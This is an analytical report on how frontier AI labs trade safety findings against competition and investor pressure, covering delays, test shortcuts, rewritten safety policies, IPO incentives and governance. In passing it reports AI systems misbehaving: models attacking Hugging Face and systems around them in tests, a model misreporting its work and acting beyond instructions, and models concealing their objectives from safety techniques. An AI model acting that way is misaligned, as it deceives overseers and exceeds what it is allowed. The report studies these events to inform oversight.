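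In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic told the appeals court that the label might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A replacement lab therefore has a reason to train its military models to refuse less, whatever its own tests show about their reliability. It would also know that rivals could replace it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place.

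## What do labs do when a safety finding threatens a release?

Labs already have to choose between launching a model as planned and acting on a test result that gives them reason not to. Whichever lab takes over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon may one day face the same choice over a promised delivery. To judge a lab's motives, we need to know what it found, what it stood to lose by acting on the finding, what it did, and what else could explain the decision. The potential loss is usually the hardest to establish, because labs rarely publish it.

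### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model largely to protect people who were not its customers, though its safety policy did not require this. Profit alone does not explain the decision if the forgone sales were large.

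Sceptics offer two other explanations, marketing and a shortage of chips. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore did not invent the danger, and although it may have welcomed the publicity, marketing alone is a poor explanation.

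The chip shortage is harder to dismiss, because large models take a lot of computing power to run and a lab that can't serve everybody has to ration access. But a lab interested only in profit would raise the price until demand fell to what it could serve. Choosing customers by whether they maintain important software makes more sense as a precaution, although some of those organisations could also pay the most.

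On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards irritated customers, and a lab held back only by a lack of chips would not have needed them. This favours the safety explanation only slightly, because two months is also long enough to bring more chips into service. Anthropic's internal capacity plans could show which obstacle disappeared first.

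The delay probably cost Anthropic less than it seems, because its model was so far ahead of trend that the company could wait two months without much fear of a rival selling an equivalent.

### OpenAI delays one model and abandons the next

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until the company had specified good enough safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

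On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and it held back one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations.

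Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. It continued smaller-scale work in August under tighter controls, and it had not finished the framework update it had expected to complete before any model became Critical. But it announced the Critical rating and its approval of the safeguards in the same post, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate protection. A lab that sets the rating date can therefore decide when the requirement to halt takes effect.

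According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed. If all of that fell on one training run, a 100-day run would take 120 days on the same chips. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving their task, the older model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement in Astra's behaviour to long-running research, so the August delay doesn't account for all of it.

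OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for slowing down. Political pressure may also have contributed. TechSpot noted that just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already asked OpenAI in June to stagger access to GPT-5.6 and approve it customer by customer. OpenAI may have preferred to set the terms of a delay itself rather than let officials set them.

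OpenAI paused despite pressure from rivals not to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

On 28 September OpenAI went further and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, but that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head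 of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe whether a model stays inside the company or goes to users.

This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August delay, because OpenAI gave up a product shortly before its launch. It had also raised its alignment standards for such models in August, before it announced that GPT-6.1 had failed, and it did not lower them again to save the launch.

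But customers would also have noticed these faults. A business can't rely on an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. OpenAI could also sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, in the meantime. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost only a month or two of sales of a better model.

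On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI has an interest in looking careful, but the cancelled launch supports its statement.

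### Shorter tests

OpenAI had been in more of a hurry in 2024, when it launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and invited staff to the launch party before the tests had begun. An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch had been stressful but the company had not cut corners. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach.

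The Wall Street Journal added in September 2024 that executives had wanted to launch before Google's event and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days. Its sources said a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card for the model rated persuasion as "medium", which its framework allowed for release. More time might therefore have changed the rating without changing the launch. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that other company policies covered it.

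That month the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models, down from months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 before release, wrote that it had relatively little time and that more effort would probably have revealed higher performance.

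OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. Its 2025 framework combines automated tests for frequent releases with slower "deep dives" by experts, and automated tests really do save time. But some faults appear only after long exploration, and one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of that model's dangerous abilities had come to light two months into testing. If testers need eight weeks on average to find a certain fault, and are equally likely to find it at any moment, their chance of finding it within *t* weeks is

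*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/8).

That gives a 96% chance of finding the fault after six months and a 12% chance after one week. If automation makes testers five times as fast, the chance after one week rises to 46%. In this example, automation makes up for a good part of the lost time, but the lab is still more likely than not to miss the fault.

The evidence that competition led OpenAI to shorten its testing of GPT-4o is fairly good, because OpenAI set the launch date before it had the test results, and people inside the company connected the date to Google. The evidence is much weaker for the 2025 models, because a lab that releases more often would shorten its tests even without a particular rival in mind. Neither set of reports shows that OpenAI ignored a test result that should have blocked a launch, but shorter testing left less time for such a result to appear.

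### Deciding that the rule does not apply

A lab can also avoid the consequences of a finding by interpreting its rules narrowly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects examples from the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises and openly criticizes the companies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. In the safety report, the company admitted that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard for protection against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the standard applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it could not reliably measure. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

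The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger, but doesn't make it a condition in the adjoining list of required safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capabilities in a tracked category. However, the list of safeguards refers to large-scale use inside the company, not to public release, so the wording is unclear enough that someone could honestly misread it.

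xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a simpler rule. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. One result just under a limit could be luck, but a developer that needs to get below 50% also has little reason to aim for 20%.

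Google promised to run new risk tests whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then that Google had run additional ones and found the new version safe. Google may well have run those tests, but outsiders could not tell, because Google wrote the rule, decided whether it applied and kept the evidence private.

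### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

A lab can change a rule it finds too burdensome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it reached the next capability level without adequate safeguards.

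Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own. It still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
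- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The promises therefore apply only to very advanced systems, and they are hard to trigger. If Anthropic has five such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it has only a 33% chance of getting strong evidence about all five. Anthropic promises no delay if it is in a close race with one careless competitor.

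Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Gallagher recounts that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

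This argument has some support in the race models, where a firm that slows down alone may only hand its lead to rivals, and conditional promises can sustain restraint if firms can check on one another. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling, and it depends on the assumption that pausing alone would do little to change how rivals, customers or lawmakers behave.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason in remarks that Gallagher quotes. He wrote that the policy had put Anthropic under heavy pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities it covered. If a test result automatically stops an important product, everybody who interprets the test has a motive to call the result inconclusive. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If results no longer trigger a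 pause automatically, the findings may be more honest, but the company also has more freedom to do nothing about them.

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that threatened their returns. Anthropic did drop its promise before it had to make a large sacrifice to keep it. Its staff blamed competitors rather than investors, though the two pressures are hard to separate when a lab needs to stay near the front of the field to raise money. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued that the labs had created the race by resisting laws that would have turned their voluntary promises into obligations.

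Few other decisions have such good evidence of a cause. A senior executive and a designer of the policy both said that competitive or commercial pressure mattered, and neither statement makes the company look good. Timing alone would have been misleading, because the new policy took effect on the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum. That dispute was about contract terms, and Anthropic can hardly have rewritten the whole policy in response on the same day. Staff also began using an early version of Mythos Preview that day. Perhaps the company expected its next models to make the old promise harder to keep, but there is no public evidence that the old policy would have stopped Mythos Preview.

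Anthropic had previously loosened a requirement at a convenient time. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would add little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier instead of just before a release.

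### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. It announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. The framework then requires it to judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark.

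On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter than Anthropic's new one. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals have been careful. So if nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in force but Anthropic has no duty to wait. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations and the company was already rewriting its framework in August 2026.

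The clause's required comparison with a rival can also hide the combined risk from several labs relaxing their safeguards. Suppose one careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%, and every other lab that relaxes its safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points. Each lab can call its own contribution small next to the first increase, but five such labs add 1.5 points together. A promise to stay safer than the worst competitor does little to prevent this, because the worst competitor may be very unsafe. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

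Shared rules would make such exceptions less necessary. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed common safety standards for all labs. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

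### Short delays, but no long ones

The main decisions compare as follows.

| Model | Finding | Cost of acting | What the lab did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Could exploit unknown flaws in major software | About two months of general sales | Limited access | Publicity, shortage of chips |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Same class of model | Blocked requests, annoyed users | General release with safeguards | More chips, demand for wider access |
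| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical hacking ability | Weeks of delay, costly monitoring | Delay, then release with safeguards | Hugging Face attack, political threats |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, exceeded its instructions | A month or two without a better product | Cancelled the release | Faults that customers would notice |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No known result that should have blocked it | Launching after Google's event | Tested for a week, launched on time | A week may have been enough |
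| o3, April 2025 | No known result that should have blocked it | A later launch | Gave some testers only days | Faster automated tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Lied more often than xAI's limit allowed | Retraining or withholding it | Released it | Limit not meant for coding models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High hacking ability | Stronger safeguards first | Released it, disputing the rule | Untidy wording |

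All the known cases of restraint were short. Samaa TV reported in July 2025 that Altman had delayed OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, for a second time. He wanted more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI released it in August. No leading lab is publicly known to have held a model back for many months while a rival sold an equivalent.

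The delays also seem to have done the labs little commercial harm, though no lab has published figures that would prove it. Anthropic had a large lead with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a new model on sale when it cancelled GPT-6.1. The August pause is the hardest case to square with the cynical view that labs delay only when they have little to lose. OpenAI lost training time, and race models predict that a lab under pressure from a strong rival will cut corners, not add tests. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and may have expected the government to step in, so moving quickly was riskier than usual.

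That pause also shows that a lab can hold back for a few weeks even if its rivals do not. Longer delays may depend more on what rivals do. OpenAI now argues for common rules, and Anthropic promises to delay only when it is well ahead or when its competitors are equally careful.

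## What do investors and a stock market listing change?

Holding a model back for many months would cost a lab far more than the short delays it has accepted so far, and its investors would bear much of the loss. Anthropic gained many new investors on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). The $81.3 billion sale beat the IPO record SpaceX had set in June, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The shares closed just above $97 on the first day and fell more than 10% on the second.

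### What investors can do

Investors can withhold money or attach conditions to it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile on an investment site, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on milestones. Such conditions can influence a launch even if the investor never discusses safety. For example, if a milestone concerned sales, delaying a model could cost the lab a payment.

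Some investors are also suppliers. *Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO, $1.4 Trillion* (Parekh, 2026) reported that companies in the AI chip supply chain planned to put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside the offering. A chip maker that owns part of a lab gains from both chip sales and its stake when the lab trains larger models, so it has less reason than other shareholders to welcome a slowdown.

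Shareholders can also sell. That takes no money out of the company, but it can lower the share price, and the company then has to issue more shares to raise the same amount. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million new shares at $83 each, or 830 million at $60. A falling price also hurts employees who own shares. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, which left most of their holdings exposed to changes in the price.

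Shareholders can usually elect directors, though Anthropic has severely limited that power. They can also sue, most easily over what a company told them before they bought shares.

### Whom a prospectus protects

A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to people who might buy its shares. The US Securities Act of 1933 requires one for a public offering. Anthropic filed a confidential draft in June and published its prospectus on 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic started marketing its shares exactly 15 days after publishing.

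The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, so the law relies on the threat of lawsuits. Buyers can recover losses if a prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one that readers need to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so they have good reason to question managers before they sign.

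Suppose Anthropic had concealed a serious security failure and its shares fell from $83 to $60 when the failure became public. Buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on all 980 million shares. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. This test explains why companies warn of harm to shareholders and say little about harm to anybody else. In the earlier example of an accident that would cost society $2 billion, the lab bore $200 million, or about 0.01% of Anthropic's value at listing. Its lawyers could plausibly decide that investors did not need to know about such an accident, whereas the prospectus mentions catastrophe because it could ruin the company.

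Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the investment manias of the railway age, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the harm to everyone else. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the prospectus and never mentions workers losing their skills.

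Securities law can still bring out facts that matter to the public. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled, in a case about a security bug at Google+, that a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. It would therefore have been risky for Anthropic to write only that its models might one day access systems they should not. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic disclosed incidents in which four models had accessed external systems during security tests. It had already described similar incidents in a post on 9 October, so securities law may not have prompted this disclosure.

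The duty continues after the listing. A listed company must report to investors every quarter, and it normally has four business days to disclose a cyberattack once it decides that the attack is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would very likely count as material.

### What Anthropic told investors

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also doubted that any single insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic accident.

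Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including safety research, and the company warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Yet Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Anthropic has thus told investors that competition requires it to rely more on systems it may become less able to check.

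Anthropic presents safety as something that attracts business customers, but it also warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue. Neither statement proves much, because the first is good advertising and the second protects the company from lawsuits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a more useful, specific admission that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of a new model to protect its weights from theft.

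Anthropic also describes how it might delay a release. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes a process in which an internal team first checks whether a model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to postpone the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. Anthropic thus keeps discretion over releases, much as it did when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

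Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees), but it wanted other limits to apply to the whole industry.

The risk section also covers political trouble. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the dangers and quotes Anthropic's warning that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. Customers might postpone purchases or demand more protection in their contracts.

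### How computing commitments make waiting expensive

Mowshowitz estimated that in October Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. In November EconoTimes put its infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. Anthropic has since raised $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). That would bring its cash to about $250 billion before fees, little more than a quarter of the November figure. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, so it can meet them only by growing quickly or raising more money.

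Fixed commitments make a delay more expensive because the lab cannot save money by waiting. A delay of *m* months costs roughly

*m* · (*G* − *S*),

where *G* is the monthly income that the new model would have brought in, before computing costs, and *S* is the monthly computing bill that the lab avoids by waiting. Suppose that *G* is $2 billion and that the computing reserved for the model costs $1.5 billion a month. If the lab can cancel the reservation, a three-month delay costs $1.5 billion. If it has to pay anyway, *S* is zero and the same delay costs $6 billion.

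This overstates the loss, because a lab can use the spare chips to serve existing customers or run safety experiments. A company with $250 billion can also survive losing $6 billion. Anthropic's commitments give it a much stronger reason to avoid a slowdown lasting years, because its revenue might then never catch up with its bills. That fits the labs' record of short delays and no long ones, but the record would look the same if too few rivals were willing to wait.

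Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should have its finance chief model a 90-day delay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has already made its safety promises very hard to keep.

### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments, and the plans based on them, are adequate. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger other AI systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Sharma asks how the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and who would make sure that managers got the approvals before going ahead.

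The board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive. The trust elects a majority of the directors and can generally remove them, so it could replace a board that kept launching dangerous models, though this would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and not all of them are AI specialists. Anthropic announced that one of them is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

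A single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the general votes, which also lets them choose the remaining directors. According to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees own shares that could lose value in a long delay, so they have a financial interest that the trustees lack. But many of them may have joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they could use the same power to defend a delay.

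Outside shareholders have very little say at Anthropic. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, and a separate class held mainly by strategic business partners carries none. An investor who wants to enforce the trust agreement in court must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. Ten percent of all shares would have cost about $150 billion at the listing price. The required stake would have cost less because non-voting shares don't count towards it, but almost no investor could afford it.

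### What public benefit status protects

Delaware law protects decisions by directors of a public benefit corporation about how to balance profit, public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The directors must be informed and disinterested, and their decision must not be one that every person of sound judgement would reject. Directors who delayed a model because of a credible danger would pass that test easily.

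Directors of an ordinary company would probably pass a similar one, because courts let them sacrifice this year's profit for the long-term good of the business. They face more legal risk if they openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist, the classified-ads site, had adopted to protect its community from a future owner's pursuit of profit. Public benefit status therefore matters most for a precaution that would never pay for itself, such as protecting strangers from harm that nobody could trace to the company.

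But the law doesn't require the cautious choice. Directors who decide to launch are equally protected, and only shareholders can sue over how they struck the balance. The listing has made such a suit much easier to bring. In an unlisted public benefit corporation, shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue, which would be about $30 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price. In a listed one, $2 million of stock is enough. Shareholders could use this right whether they think the company is reckless or too careful.

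The company must also report periodically on how it has served the public. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's statements describe effort rather than results, which makes it hard to argue that the company has failed.

OpenAI has had a comparable structure since October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt a release. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on safety and security questions, its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns.

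On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's general duty to balance interests, but it is weaker in other respects. When the structure took effect, almost the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. The foundation also received about 26% of the company, so a costly delay would reduce the value of its endowment, whereas Anthropic's trust has no economic stake.

Google DeepMind has no such structure of its own. It is a division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes. DeepMind spent years asking for more independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising profits more easily than a company that sells little except AI. But because Alphabet is so large, a fault in one model is less likely to be material to its shareholders,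 and securities law may therefore require less disclosure from Google DeepMind than from Anthropic.

### Has an investor ever changed a safety decision?

There is no public evidence that an investor has made a frontier lab skip a test, ignore a safety finding or release a model it wanted to hold back. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's safety policy, points out that each time the company loosened its promises, its valuation had risen since the time before. But Anthropic's valuation was climbing throughout, so any changes to the policy, even ones that made it stricter, would have coincided with a higher valuation.

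Investors have used money to change who controls a lab. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the terms allowed the total to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. In May, after talks with the two attorneys general, it had dropped its original plan to end the nonprofit's control, so investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed.

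Investors have also helped to reverse a decision by a board that had every formal power. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. One director, Helen Toner, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, but a law firm's review concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. The episode therefore offers little evidence about safety decisions, but it strongly suggests that a trust or foundation may be unable to use its legal powers if staff and funders both object.

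### Growth against candour

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for market share and investors' cash are likely to produce the worst outcomes. Dario Amodei (2026) partly agrees. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom", but he thinks companies can also compete on safety.

Research on other listed companies gives some support to the worry. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper, and 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that injury rates were higher at companies that only just met analysts' forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers who are slightly short of a target seem to save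 money on safety. Anthropic's founders have less reason than most executives to worry about losing their jobs, but they still need to keep their staff and pay for their computing.

Anthropic soon faced its first test as a listed company. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 100 technical employees would move to safety work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares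 jumped.

Little can be concluded from that jump. Investors may have been optimistic about the whole market, as the headline of a German report, *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026), suggests. The delay did not affect any product then on sale. It may also be the delay that Anthropic had disclosed in October. If so, shareholders knew about it when they bought, and the company had decided on it before it had a share price to protect.

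If it is the same delay, disclosure to investors helped candour slightly. Anthropic told investors in October because a slower model could affect their returns, and the public learned about the delay more than a month before Amodei's essay. The law gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the financial cost of its caution, but it gives labs much less reason to disclose dangers that wouldn't cost shareholders money.

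Less of the pressure to grow comes from the listing itself. Anthropic had made most of its computing commitments while it was still private, and selling shares gave it more cash to survive a delay. The listing adds a public share price that falls when the company disappoints investors, and thousands of employees can watch that price.

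## How much do labs disclose voluntarily, and can outsiders check it?

Securities law requires companies to report dangers that could harm their shareholders. To learn about dangers to everyone else, the public has relied mostly on voluntary disclosure, meaning safety information that labs publish without being legally required to. California and the EU now require labs to disclose some of this information, but labs still decide much of what goes into a system card, which research their staff may publish, and which outsiders may see the evidence.

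### Scoring what labs publish

A group led by Stanford researchers has measured AI developers' transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 index.

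The comparison is rough, because the researchers changed many of the indicators for 2025 and added developers such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But low scores for xAI and Midjourney don't explain the whole fall, since the average without them would still be only about 45. Cooperation also affects the results. In 2024 developers prepared reports for the index, and each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted reports and the researchers wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI.

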